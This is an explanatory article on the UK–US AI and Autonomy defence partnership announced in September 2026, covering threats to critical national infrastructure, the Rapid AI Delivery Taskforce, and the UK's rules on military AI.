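# The UK–US defence partnership on AI and critical infrastructure, September 2026

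## Background: infrastructure, military AI and the alliance before September 2026

The UK–US AI and Autonomy partnership is a planned collaboration on artificial intelligence (AI) between the British Ministry of Defence and the US Department of War, as the US Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025. Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, announced it on 22 September 2026 while visiting New York for the United Nations General Assembly. According to that morning's press release from the Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), the partnership is meant to protect the UK's critical national infrastructure, deter adversaries and speed up the delivery of military technology that both countries can use together. Work on it was only starting then, and the two governments have published little about it since.

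### Critical national infrastructure

In British official usage, national infrastructure means the systems a country needs to function from day to day, including sites, equipment, and the people, processes and information that keep them running. Critical national infrastructure (CNI) is the part whose loss would do serious harm. The *Contact Us* page of the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises British organisations on physical and personnel security, sets out the official test. An asset, system or network counts as CNI if its loss or compromise could badly damage the delivery of essential services, taking into account deaths and economic or social effects. It also counts if the loss could significantly affect national security, national defence or the functioning of the state. Some sites qualify on other grounds. A chemical works, for example, may supply no essential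 service but still need protection because it could endanger the public.

The National Protective Security Authority says the UK has thirteen critical national infrastructure sectors but lists fourteen: chemicals, civil nuclear, communications, data centres, defence, emergency services, energy, finance, food, government, health, space, transport and water. Data centres probably account for the difference. The government gave them critical national infrastructure status on 12 September 2024, but *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024), a written statement to Parliament from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, placed data infrastructure within the communications sector rather than making it a separate sector.

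Only some of the infrastructure in a listed sector is critical national infrastructure (CNI). Each sector's lead government department decides what passes the test. A pumping station that serves one village, for example, is water infrastructure but not CNI.

For the owner of a site, the status mostly brings attention from government. *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, the UK government's press release on the 2024 decision, promised a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies, and coordination of the emergency services in an incident, but not military protection. Owners' legal duties are separate. Under plans in the government's *Data centres* policy paper, updated in March 2026, data centres above certain thresholds will have to take proportionate measures against risk, and the communications regulator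 Ofcom will oversee them. The 2024 designation also covers cloud operators such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so American companies run part of what the UK counts as its critical infrastructure.

Infrastructure can fail without being attacked, in ways that surveillance of the sea or sky would not prevent. When the UK government argued for the new status, it cited the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, in which a security company's faulty software update disrupted the systems that hold appointments, prescriptions and health records at 60% of GP practices.

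The Ministry of Defence runs the partnership and has the ships, aircraft and sensors, but other departments are responsible for most of the infrastructure sectors, and private companies own much of the equipment. Ministers for digital affairs and for energy, for example, signed the government's October 2026 proposals on protecting undersea cables and pipelines. Burnham's office also used the term "critical infrastructure" loosely when it described the infrastructure as running "from sea lanes to air space". Neither is a sector on the NPSA's list; the closest is transport.

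### Terms from military AI

Most AI in current military use is software that has learned from many examples to recognise something, such as the sound of a particular engine or the outline of a vehicle in a photograph, or to produce something, such as a summary of a long report. Armed forces use it to sort sensor data, help steer vehicles and process paperwork.

Autonomy is the ability of a machine to carry out a task, such as navigating or tracking, without a person directing each step. It comes in degrees and can differ from task to task within the same machine. A drone that a pilot steers by radio is uncrewed but has very little autonomy. If the operator only enters a destination and the drone finds its own way round obstacles, it has autonomy in navigation, though a person may still make every other decision, including the choice of target. Autonomy does not require modern AI, since a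 simple autopilot holds an aircraft's height and heading by fixed rules. Underwater vehicles need more autonomy than aircraft because radio waves barely penetrate the sea, so an operator on shore cannot steer them continuously.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago generally no longer is. The models behind the newest versions of chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples. The same model can translate a maintenance log, write a computer program and answer a question about maritime law. A program trained only to tell a submarine from a whale by its sound is not a frontier model, however accurate it is. The distinction matters because a government that promises "the latest AI technology" could mean either a frontier model or a specialised one, and the two differ in who builds them,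 what they cost and how they fail.

Interoperability is the ability of two countries' systems to exchange data and work together. Suppose a Norwegian patrol aircraft finds a submarine. Its systems are interoperable with a British frigate's if the position appears at once on the frigate's screens, but barely interoperable if a sailor has to type in coordinates read out over the radio. AI makes interoperability harder because a shared data format is no longer enough. A British crew that receives the label "probable submarine" from American software also needs some idea of what data the software was trained on and how often it is wrong.

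### AUKUS

AUKUS is a two-part security pact that Australia, the UK and the United States announced in September 2021. Under Pillar I, the UK and the United States are helping Australia acquire a fleet of conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines, and the UK and Australia plan to build a new class to a shared design. Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI, autonomy and undersea drones, and does not centre on a single product. The Prime Minister's Office presented the 2026 partnership as building on AUKUS. It gave as its main example of what the allies could already do together an AUKUS test from the previous week, in which a British uncrewed submarine fired a US torpedo. It named a British and an American office to do the partnership's work, but no Australian one.

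### Why infrastructure had become a defence concern

Seabed cables carry about 99% of the UK's international data traffic, and undersea pipelines deliver half of the gas that heats British homes. Defence Secretary John Healey gave both figures to reporters on 9 April 2026 (Ministry of Defence, *Defence Secretary No9 speech*, 2026). Much of this equipment lies unprotected on or just below the seabed and comes ashore at a fairly small number of landing sites, according to *Critical Undersea Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2026), a white paper from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The network is resilient, and the public rarely notices a fault. But the law is outdated, as the main offence of damaging a cable dates from 1885 and refers to "telegraphic" communications.

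Healey was speaking that day to disclose a Russian operation. By his account, a Russian Akula-class attack submarine had sailed into the waters north of the UK while two specialised submarines operated around British cables and pipelines. The two belonged to GUGI, Russia's Main Directorate for Deep-Sea Research. He said its vessels were built to survey underwater infrastructure in peacetime and sabotage it in a conflict. According to the UK government's press release that day, *UK exposes covert Russian submarine operation in and around UK waters*, British forces quickly judged the attack submarine to be a distraction from the other two. The Royal Navy sent the frigate HMS St Albans, a tanker and helicopters, and the Royal Air Force sent P-8 patrol aircraft. Ships and aircraft dropped sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines. Tracking the submarines took more than a month, 500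 British personnel and over 450 hours of flying. That effort helps explain why a defence ministry would want to automate more of its surveillance.

Healey reported no sign of damage, and Britain accused Russia of surveillance and preparation, not sabotage. The submarines stayed out of British territorial waters, according to the Reuters report *UK says it deployed military to deter Russian submarines from attack* (Muvija M and Demony, 2026). They were in the exclusive economic zone, a much wider belt of sea where a coastal state controls resources but foreign warships may sail. The declassified picture in the government's release shows GUGI vessels at their base in northern Russia, not at work over a cable, so the public has only the word of the British government and its allies for what the vessels did at sea. Russia denies the allegations, according to MarineLink's *Britain Invests $121m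 in Defense Systems to Counter Subsea Russian Threats* (2026). Norway and the Netherlands joined the UK government's *Joint Statement on Russian submarine activity in the Atlantic* (2026), which British diplomats delivered in Vienna on 16 April. Norway's support adds some credibility to the British account because Norway had sent its own frigate and P-8 to the operation.

Similar episodes had happened before. On 19 November 2025, Healey issued a public warning about the Yantar, a GUGI spy ship, and said it had probed British defences before (Defense News, *UK defense secretary warns Russia over spy ship course*, 2025). A frigate and P-8s tracked the ship near UK waters, and the UK government says lasers were pointed at British pilots during the encounter. The government also reports a 30% rise over two years in Russian vessels "threatening UK waters", but does not give the underlying counts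 or define a threat.

NATO countries in the North Atlantic and the Baltic have had a series of cable and pipeline outages since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Muvija M and Demony note that civilian ships dragging their anchors caused most of them. The crews may or may not have meant to do it, and DCMS concedes that deliberate interference can be hard to tell from an accident. Better sensors mainly help identify which ship broke a cable, rather than whether its crew did so on purpose.

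The record of drone activity near defence sites consists of incident counts rather than one well-documented case. The Ministry of Defence's *New powers for Defence personnel to defeat drones*, a press release of 2 February 2026, gives 266 reported incidents in 2025, up from 126 in 2024. The ministry did not say who was responsible. By September, The Independent was reporting about 340 incidents in a year, according to a Ukrainian summary of its story, InternetUA's *Дрони майже щодня фіксують поблизу військових баз Британії* (2026). Tobias Ellwood, a former Conservative defence minister, told the newspaper that Russia and Iran were certainly behind many of them. The ministry declined to say whom it suspected and attributed the rise to better reporting, better detection equipment and more alert personnel.

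Both explanations may be partly right, but the published totals cannot separate them, because a hobbyist who strays over a fence and a foreign agent who photographs a runway each add one to the count. The figures also cover military sites, which are only a small part of CNI, so they are weak evidence about drone activity near power stations or ports. They do show that bases were recording unidentified drones several times a week and often could not act alone. Under the law in February, only the police and certain other agencies could interfere with a drone to prevent a crime. The Armed Forces Bill, which the government introduced on 15 January 2026, would let authorised defence personnel bring down a threatening drone without police help and extend the power to drones on land and in the water.

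The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, is the usual official source on attacks on computer networks. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that the centre dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting CNI and its "supporting ecosystem" in the twelve months to May 2026. About three quarters had links to hostile states. Richard Horne, who heads the centre, named Iran, China and Russia in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. This is a stronger attribution than anyone in government has offered for the drones, but the total includes incidents at organisations that support CNI, and an incident could be counted without interrupting a service.

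### The change of prime minister

Keir Starmer was Prime Minister when Healey disclosed the submarine operation, and his government started much of the British response to these threats. It put an extra £100 million into the P-8 aircraft, brought forward the Armed Forces Bill and launched Atlantic Bastion, a programme to combine uncrewed vessels and sensors with the navy's warships and aircraft. Burnham succeeded him on 20 July 2026. He had spent most of the previous decade outside Parliament as mayor of Greater Manchester and had little experience of foreign affairs.

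Nothing in Burnham's first weeks as prime minister pointed clearly towards a defence agreement on AI. On 1 September, in *PM statement to the House of Commons*, Burnham (2026) set out his government's direction and spoke of defence almost entirely in terms of Ukraine, where he promised to keep his predecessor's policy. The published text mentions neither AI nor the United States. On infrastructure, he raised two problems that military surveillance would not help solve: water supplies that failed over the summer for lack of reservoirs, and businesses waiting too long for a connection to the electricity grid.

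Relations with Washington had been uneven. Earlier in the year, President Donald Trump had criticised the British response to the war in Iran and called the Royal Navy's aircraft carriers "toys". Burnham spoke to Trump twice by phone after taking office and said the two had "found a connection"; Trump called him "a nice guy" but "unfortunately" a liberal, according to ABC News' *Andy Burnham seeks common ground with Trump at the UN* (2026). Burnham went to New York because he wanted American air-defence missiles for Ukraine and an end to the fighting with Iran. He also hoped to avoid a quarrel over a British ban on trade with Israeli settlements in the West Bank. He met Trump for the first time on 22 September, the day of the announcement.

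## What was announced and what it commits each country to

Downing Street announced the partnership in a press release at 8:38 am British time on 22 September, before Burnham had met Trump or spoken at the United Nations. The release described the day's events in advance. Burnham gave his speech that evening in New York. Almost everything the public knows about the partnership comes from the press release and one sentence of the speech.

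### The press release and the speech

The release covered the whole New York visit, and its headline was about AI diplomacy and the torpedo firing. Further down, the Prime Minister's Office wrote that Burnham would announce "the launch of work" with the United States on the partnership. Read literally, this means officials were only starting to build a partnership. The summary at the top of the release fits that reading, because it describes the two countries as preparing to go further together. Burnham's quotation, however, refers to "our new defence partnership with the United States", as if it already existed. "The launch of work" is probably more accurate, because press offices write such quotations to sound impressive.

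The speech supports the cautious reading. Burnham told the assembly that "we are developing" the partnership to protect critical national infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership*, The Next Web). He gave no further detail.

Burnham (2026), in *PM speech at UNGA*, was more specific about other plans. He proposed a national centre against hostile states' disinformation, and said that Britain's security chiefs would start the work and that the centre would detect, attribute and disrupt attacks. He also warned of cyber attacks on British companies and institutions, and said AI would "multiply the threat". But he gave that warning in a passage about Russian disinformation and did not connect it to the partnership, so it is poor evidence that the partnership covers cyber attacks.

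Burnham's office said the partnership would help the UK protect critical national infrastructure, "from sea lanes to air space", by detecting threats and deterring adversaries. The partnership would also bring together the UK Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID) and the US Department of War's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to speed up the delivery of "trusted, interoperable capabilities" in AI and autonomy. Downing Street did not mention infrastructure in its sentence about the two offices, so their work could fit that description even if it were only on software that steers drones over a battlefield.

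Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026), a short news report published the next day, describes the partnership as "focused partly" on infrastructure. That is a fair reading of the release, but Burnham gave infrastructure as the only purpose in the speech to the UN. The partnership's name and the choice of offices suggest a general programme of military AI, with infrastructure protection as one use for the results. If so, Burnham's description was too narrow, but this will remain uncertain until the offices name a project.

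The infrastructure in question is British. Burnham spoke of "our" infrastructure and his office wrote of helping the UK, but neither mentioned American ports, cables or power stations. The benefits to the United States would be less concrete: stronger deterrence, a technological edge for both countries, and British systems that work with American ones. The help on offer is technology, and neither Burnham nor his office promised that American forces would guard anything in Britain.

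The promise is also limited to detecting and deterring threats. For a seabed cable, detection could mean noticing that a ship has slowed down above it for no obvious reason, and deterrence would mean persuading the ship's owner that someone will notice. Downing Street did not say that the partnership would stop ships or repair cables. It promised AI from "both sides of the Atlantic" but named no company, model or product, so the offices could use frontier models, specialised programs or both.

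The table sets the two texts side by side.

| | Press release, morning of 22 September | UN speech, evening of 22 September |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect UK infrastructure; detect threats; deter adversaries; deliver interoperable technology faster | Protect UK infrastructure |
| Scope | AI and autonomy, "from sea lanes to air space" | AI for defence; no area named |
| Agencies | TF RAID and CDAO | Absent |
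| Money | Absent | Absent |
| Timetable | Absent, beyond the start of work | Absent |
| Legal form | Absent | Absent |
| Oversight | Absent | Absent |

The partnership can begin without a published budget because each office already has its own staff and money. Those would probably be enough for meetings, joint tests and some exchange of software. They would not pay for a new network of sensors around the British coast, so there is little reason to expect one until funding is announced.

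Downing Street named no first project and gave no date for a full agreement, so progress is hard to judge.

The closest thing to a commitment on oversight is the word "trusted", which Burnham's office did not define. It could mean that engineers have tested a system thoroughly, that it is secure against hackers, or only that it comes from a friendly supplier. The office also did not say who would approve a shared system for use, who would answer for its mistakes, or whether the work extends to weapons. The torpedo firing reported in the same release shows that the two countries already cooperate on armed uncrewed vessels, but that test was part of AUKUS, and the description of the partnership mentions only "capabilities".

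The governments can disclose more when they have a definite project, as a recent AUKUS announcement shows. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II Advanced Capabilities webinar transcript* (2026), Healey met the American defence chief, Pete Hegseth, and Australia's deputy prime minister in Singapore on 30 May, where they announced the first "signature project" under Pillar II. The project covers payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with deliveries starting in 2027. One of its aims is to protect critical infrastructure on the seabed.

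When Burnham announced the partnership, the UK and the United States already had a joint project through AUKUS for protecting seabed infrastructure, with a product and a date. His office did not explain how AUKUS and the new partnership would divide the work. Two guesses are that the partnership will supply software for vehicles that AUKUS equips, or that it will concentrate on the air. Australia's absence from the partnership could matter, because any software the British and American offices develop for undersea vehicles would be of limited use to AUKUS if they could not share it with Australia.

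### What an agreement could bind

Governments can put this kind of cooperation on paper in several ways, some of which hold them to more than others.

A treaty binds both states in international law, even after a change of government, unless one withdraws on the terms the treaty allows. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, a British government normally has to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. The AUKUS countries signed a treaty in 2021 so they could exchange information on naval nuclear propulsion. A treaty on military AI could, for instance, oblige the United States to keep supplying a system, or the UK to pay a share of its cost.

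Defence ministries more often use a memorandum of understanding. It can be as detailed as a treaty and cover who pays, who owns the resulting software and how each side protects the other's secrets. British governments regard these memoranda as political commitments without legal force. They do not have to lay them before Parliament, and they leave many unpublished. American officials have sometimes regarded defence memoranda as legally binding, so the two governments could sign the same document and disagree about whether it binds them in law.

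A statement of intent is usually looser, recording what governments hope to do together and leaving the details to later documents. A month before Burnham went to New York, Britain published one on military AI, the Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026). It sets out an AI partnership with Ukraine, in the names of Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Its last line states that it "does not create legally binding obligations".

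Even so, the Ukrainian declaration gives several details missing from the table. It provides for government teams to develop AI models together, arrange secure access to data and computing power, and carry out joint assurance, which means collecting evidence that a system works as intended. It also sets out separate work for companies and universities. Each country keeps control of its own data, and national rules on intellectual property and exports still apply. Senior defence officials are to lead the work, starting with pilot projects, and the two governments promised further arrangements "within the next few months".

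The declaration also lets Britain and Ukraine share the results of their work with trusted allies by mutual agreement. TF RAID would presumably need Kyiv's consent to give CDAO anything it had developed with Ukraine. Downing Street said nothing about sharing with third countries under the American partnership, and nobody has said whether Britain could pass American software to Ukraine or another NATO country.

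In its press release, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office called the UK's deal with Ukraine a "landmark AI deal" that the two countries had "signed today", even though the document had no legal force. Four weeks later, it did not describe the US partnership as a signed deal. The simplest explanation is that there was nothing to sign yet.

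The American partnership therefore appears to be at an earlier stage than any of these agreements, with only a public announcement that officials have begun work. If a document follows, it is more likely to be a memorandum or a declaration than a treaty, given how Britain handled Ukraine and how defence ministries usually cooperate. An unpublished memorandum could already exist, though "launch of work" would be an odd way to describe it.

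On the public evidence, neither country has taken on an obligation that the other could enforce. Britain made a political promise when its prime minister told the UN that the work was under way, and he would face some embarrassment if it came to nothing. The United States could withdraw with little political damage because the promise was Britain's, and British ministers would have no published text to hold the Americans to.

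The two offices can still do useful work without a firm agreement. British and American officials have long-standing arrangements for sharing classified information, and engineers can compare test results without a treaty. A firm agreement would matter more if British forces came to rely on a shared system, because they would then need to know whether American support would continue and on what terms.

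### The American side

There is no known statement about the partnership from the White House, the Department of War or CDAO. The Next Web and Business Quarter based their reports on what the British government had said. An American department could have posted a notice on its website that the press missed, but the British government is the only known source for the claim that CDAO has agreed to take part.

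That claim is probably true, because Downing Street would have taken a considerable risk by naming an American military office without its consent on the morning of the prime minister's first meeting with the president. It is still not known how senior the official who consented was, or whether the Americans understand the work as Burnham described it. CDAO might, for example, see the arrangement as a way to test software with an ally and have no particular interest in British cables or airports.

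Downing Street's account of Burnham's meeting with Trump, *PM meeting with President Trump of the United States* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), does not mention AI or the partnership, although the meeting was an obvious occasion for Trump to endorse it. The account covers trade, migration, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, Ukraine, Diego Garcia, the Falkland Islands and the case of Jimmy Lai, a British citizen whose release Burnham requested.

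The account's omission of the partnership suggests that it was not an important part of the meeting. Burnham's office had promoted the partnership to the press that morning and had good reason to report any support from the president. But governments write these accounts selectively, and this one is short. The two men talked for longer than the planned 30 minutes, according to the Associated Press report *Trump praises new British PM Andy Burnham* (Lawless, 2026), and could have mentioned the partnership in passing or left it to officials.

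Stan reports that hours before Burnham's speech, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. Burnham therefore could not count on general American enthusiasm for cooperation on AI. Trump's position does not rule out a partnership between two defence ministries, though, since that would involve building military technology together rather than accepting international rules.

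### Follow-up to early December 2026

Burnham made a statement to the House of Commons on 12 October about the General Assembly and other international events. He again mentioned the planned disinformation centre, and told MPs about a new partnership with Germany against "hybrid" threats, such as sabotage. He also said Britain was open to Germany joining the fighter aircraft programme it shares with Italy and Japan. He spoke about the Middle East and the Falklands when describing his meeting with Trump. He did not mention the AI partnership in any of these passages, although they covered the New York trip and new defence work with allies.

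Burnham did describe one kind of security cooperation with the United States. After incidents at RAF Fairford and RAF Molesworth, the two governments were in close contact about protecting the bases they share. British officials thought it highly likely that the Fairford incident had been coordinated in Iran. The partnership is meant to help with work similar to protecting bases from intruders, but Burnham credited the response to police and military personnel. He did not suggest that the new AI work had played a part, which was unlikely only three weeks after the announcement.

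On the day of that statement, Stuart Anderson, a Conservative MP, asked in a written question how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. Uma Kumaran replied for the Foreign Office on 20 October. According to UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), she cited a UN resolution that Britain had co-sponsored, the REAIM international process on responsible military AI, and work with NATO allies. She did not cite the partnership, but she had no particular reason to mention a programme for developing technology when the question was about regulation. Her answer does suggest that the Foreign Office was not relying on the partnership to set rules for military AI.

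The Ministry of Defence does not appear to have given any written answer about the partnership, though it would be the natural department to answer questions about money, staff or a first project. Ministers may have avoided the subject, but it is at least as likely that no MP asked.

Circumstances were more pressing on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. Three days earlier, attackers had hit the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. The Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records Burnham's confirmation that the attackers had used AI tools. He said the department had taken services offline as a precaution and that there was no evidence so far of stolen personal data.

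Burnham said the government was responding with three domestic measures: an urgent investigation into the cause, an expert-led review at the department, and a rapid review of cyber defences across government. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, then asked how Britain would upgrade its defences against AI-enabled attacks. Burnham first cited a warning from the government's AI Security Institute that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, then turned to principles for AI developers.

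Burnham's list of immediate measures did not include the partnership, but the omission may not mean much. The attack was on a benefits system, while Downing Street had described the partnership in terms of sea lanes and air space. Burnham had little reason to raise the partnership if it does not deal with computer networks, though if it does, this was a good opportunity to say so.

On 2 December Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced the first two winners of a scheme to support British AI companies. The Ministry of Defence was among the departments that issued the release, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Supporting British suppliers could eventually give TF RAID more to offer its American counterpart, but the scheme is domestic, and its winners are not evidence that the partnership has produced anything.

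By early December neither government was known to have published a signed text, a budget or a list of projects for the partnership. Ten weeks is not long for two defence ministries to negotiate a memorandum, and classified work could be under way. A published document would be the clearest sign of progress, especially if it named a first project and its funder.

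## The British office: the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce

The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID) is responsible for the British share of the partnership's work. Keir Starmer launched it on 10 June 2026, during London Tech Week, to get AI to the armed forces faster than the Ministry of Defence usually does. It was little more than three months old when Burnham made his announcement. Protecting infrastructure is not among the four areas of work the ministry has given it.

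### Powers, money and the June letter

TF RAID reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, who heads the armed forces. Knighton (2026), in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, said the taskforce could hire people outside the standard recruitment process, sign contracts without several layers of approval, and take problems straight to senior decision-makers. In its launch release, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, the UK government also mentioned exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls".

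The government does not appear to have published a list of these exemptions, or the contract size at which normal approvals would apply again. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether TF RAID has a useful but limited freedom, such as hiring six engineers in a month, or a much bigger one, such as signing a £10 million contract on its own authority.

On 30 June the Ministry of Defence set aside £100 million for the taskforce over four years in *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026). The money is ringfenced, so other programmes should not be able to draw on it. It averages about £25 million a year, and the total is 0.03% of the £298 billion the plan covers. This could pay for a good deal of software engineering but not many drones. The plan has a separate allocation of over £5 billion for uncrewed systems, and the taskforce will probably supply AI for machines that the navy, army and air force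 buy themselves.

The taskforce has already outlasted several of its political sponsors. Healey, then Defence Secretary, set it up with Starmer, but Dan Jarvis had Healey's job by the end of June and Wes Streeting had it by December. Burnham kept the taskforce when he replaced Starmer. According to the Cabinet Office, Healey is now Chancellor, which may help the taskforce get more funding.

On the day of the launch, Healey, Knighton and three other senior leaders wrote to everyone in defence. Their letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), presented TF RAID as the model for a much wider change. They encouraged all staff to take AI training within a year, and promised to include AI in every major exercise, improve access to data and regularly assess what adversaries can do with AI. Apart from the training, few of the commitments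 have a date.

The letter's signatories also planned to compare British programmes with those of allies, looking for chances to run joint trials and share costs, and to work with the US government on access to American frontier models. The ministry was therefore already looking for this kind of cooperation in June. The partnership would be a natural result, though neither government has said that it grew out of the letter.

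### The four areas of work

The Military Commands, which include the navy, army and air force, decide which problems TF RAID should tackle first. Knighton said he had worked hard to keep the list short.

One area is "machine-augmented intelligence fusion", which means using AI to combine satellite images, intercepted signals, field reports and other intelligence. Knighton illustrated its value with Ukraine's air defences, which the Ukrainians moved and hid just before the Russian invasion of 2022. He argued that Russia might have destroyed them and changed the course of the war if it had had an AI tool that could find the new positions quickly. A British system might detect that a launcher had disappeared from its usual place and link this to a new radar signal from a wood 30 kilometres away. Knighton admitted that the forces should be doing this already, but said their old computer systems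 made it hard.

TF RAID is also building a live picture of the electromagnetic environment, meaning the radio, radar and jamming signals in an area. Suppose several drones lose satellite navigation as they enter the same valley. Software that compared their reports could estimate where the jammer was and which frequencies still worked, so that the next drones could take another route.

The work on planning will start at the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs British operations overseas. Knighton wants to use several AI agents there, programs that each carry out a task in steps and pass results to one another. In an evacuation of civilians, for example, one agent could draft a flight schedule while another checked it against fuel supplies and runway lengths. He complained that headquarters had "ballooned in size" over 20 to 30 years and said he wanted them to become "technology enabled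 by people". A smaller staff, however, would find it harder to catch errors in the software.

The last area is drone swarms, groups of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with each other and do not each need a pilot. Thirty drones could divide up a search area, then divide it again if an enemy shot one down. Knighton suggested that only this one of the four problems might sound difficult to a technology audience. The Ministry of Defence has since described the area more cautiously. Its web page for the taskforce, *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, refers to "exploring" what "autonomous systems" can do and does not mention swarms.

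Most of the money for the job Burnham described to the UN is in budgets that TF RAID does not control, so it would need the cooperation of the people who do. The Ministry of Defence's investment plan includes £330 million for protecting critical underwater infrastructure, including upgrades to RFA Proteus, a support ship for seabed work. It has another £20 million for AI to handle the large volumes of data from underwater surveillance, and £790 million for defending the UK and its overseas bases against drones, missiles and aircraft.

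It could still be useful to them. Detecting a missing missile launcher and detecting a ship loitering over a cable take similar software, and both depend on combining several sources that are weak on their own. The navy could also ask TF RAID to prioritise seabed surveillance, since the Commands set the order of work.

### From an idea to the front line

A small company whose software identifies ships that have switched off their tracking transponders, for example, can send its idea to TF RAID through an online "Industry Front Door". Officials promise to review every submission and try to contact companies whose ideas fit current priorities, but they warn that they may not answer everyone. This company would probably do better to describe its product as intelligence fusion than as cable protection.

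A submission cannot lead directly to a contract. The Ministry of Defence describes the Front Door as a place to exchange ideas and states that it is not a procurement process or a commitment to buy anything. A submitted idea might influence a later experiment or competition, but the ministry would run that through its "appropriate commercial channels", and the company would have to enter it separately.

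If TF RAID took up the software, it would spend a "sprint" of six to nine months testing and developing it. The ministry says successful products will then move quickly into operational use, but there is no published test of success, and it is unclear who would take over the software or pay to maintain it. Maintenance could be a large part of the cost, because crews that learn how the software finds their ships will change their behaviour, and someone will then have to retrain the model.

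The Defence AI and Autonomy Centre, which the ministry's earlier documents call the Defence AI Centre, is a likely successor to TF RAID. The ministry describes it as the "enduring centre for AI delivery", whereas TF RAID has funding for only four years. The ministry lists four other partner bodies. UK Defence Innovation pays for the development of new technology and has £1.6 billion over the same four years, sixteen times TF RAID's budget. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory employs the government's military scientists. The Cyber & Specialist Operations Command is one of the military users, and the AI Security Institute, a civilian government body, tests AI models.

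### Results so far

On the day TF RAID was launched, Knighton said it had already sped up the delivery of new AI models for detecting things underwater, and had done so faster than expected. He did not name the models or say how accurate they were. To have a result by launch day, the team must have started work earlier or helped to finish somebody else's project, which would fit its task of accelerating existing work. Underwater detection is the part of TF RAID's record most closely related to protecting cables and pipelines, though it does not fall clearly within any of the four areas.

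The next month, an MP asked the ministry how effective the armed forces' adoption of AI and drones had been. In its answer of 17 July, the ministry listed TF RAID among its investments but did not assess whether any of them had worked (UK Parliament, *Armed Forces*, 2026).

The clearest later product is a contract that the government announced on 2 December. Arondite, a British defence technology company, will receive £3.1 million to extend Cobalt, its software for coordinating missions. The Cabinet Office says the extension is part of efforts that TF RAID is leading, and will let the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. This could help the partnership, because British forces could try an American model and remove it if it performed poorly.

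TF RAID was not solely responsible for the contract, which came from a separate £180 million scheme for buying research from British AI companies. Parts of the navy and army were already using Cobalt, and three weeks earlier the Royal Navy had made its own multi-million-pound deal with the company, announced in the Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026). The government named Rowden, a British engineering company, as an early partner in June, but there is little public information about what it is doing for the taskforce.

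TF RAID's record is thin, but six months is too soon to call it a failure. A sprint that began at the launch would end between December 2026 and March 2027. The ministry has promised Parliament annual reports on its investment plan, the first by July 2027. TF RAID should have finished at least one round of work by then.

### The British rules on military AI

TF RAID must follow the law of armed conflict, like the rest of the armed forces. Most of the rules written specifically for military AI are the ministry's own policies, which it can change without Parliament's approval.

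The ministry adopted five ethical principles in June 2022, having drawn them up with a government data ethics team. The team described the work in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). The principles require the ministry to consider how a system affects people (human-centricity), make particular humans answerable for it (responsibility), ensure that its users understand it well enough (understanding), look for unfair or harmful behaviour (bias and harm mitigation), and show that it works dependably and securely (reliability).

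These principles are too broad to tell engineers what to do in practice. The Ministry of Defence set out more detailed policy in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to every defence project that includes AI, so American software that TF RAID brought into British service would have to meet it too. In the policy, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice that teams ought to follow as far as they can.

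JSP 936 does not ban any type of system. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does, and that almost any concept could be made acceptable with enough care. The policy's central requirement is "meaningful human control", through human involvement suited to the situation. For a drone swarm, the question is whether people can direct that particular swarm and answer for its actions. This flexibility lets the policy cover very different machines, but it also leaves a lot to the judgement of the people who want them.

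The ministry acknowledged that it could not yet meet its own standard. In a cover note, it called the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It told teams that fell short to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The companion volume includes a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, but the public cannot read it, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for project teams from a research project with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

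Each main defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who checks that suitable processes exist and submits a yearly statement backed by evidence, but does not personally test or certify systems. In *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence listed 17 organisations with such an officer and judged its own progress to be "at a formative stage", with gaps in skills and data management. TF RAID was set up later and works across several of those organisations, and it is not clear which officer is responsible for its projects.

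The exemptions that help TF RAID move quickly do not seem to cover these rules. The UK government said at the launch that the taskforce would work within the same "strict policies and assurance processes" as all other defence AI. Knighton said humans would remain accountable for decisions to use lethal force. But he credited the underwater result partly to the taskforce's "policy freedoms", and said that greater opportunities justified greater risks. If speed weakens the safeguards, the taskforce will probably neglect the recommended steps in JSP 936 before the compulsory ones.

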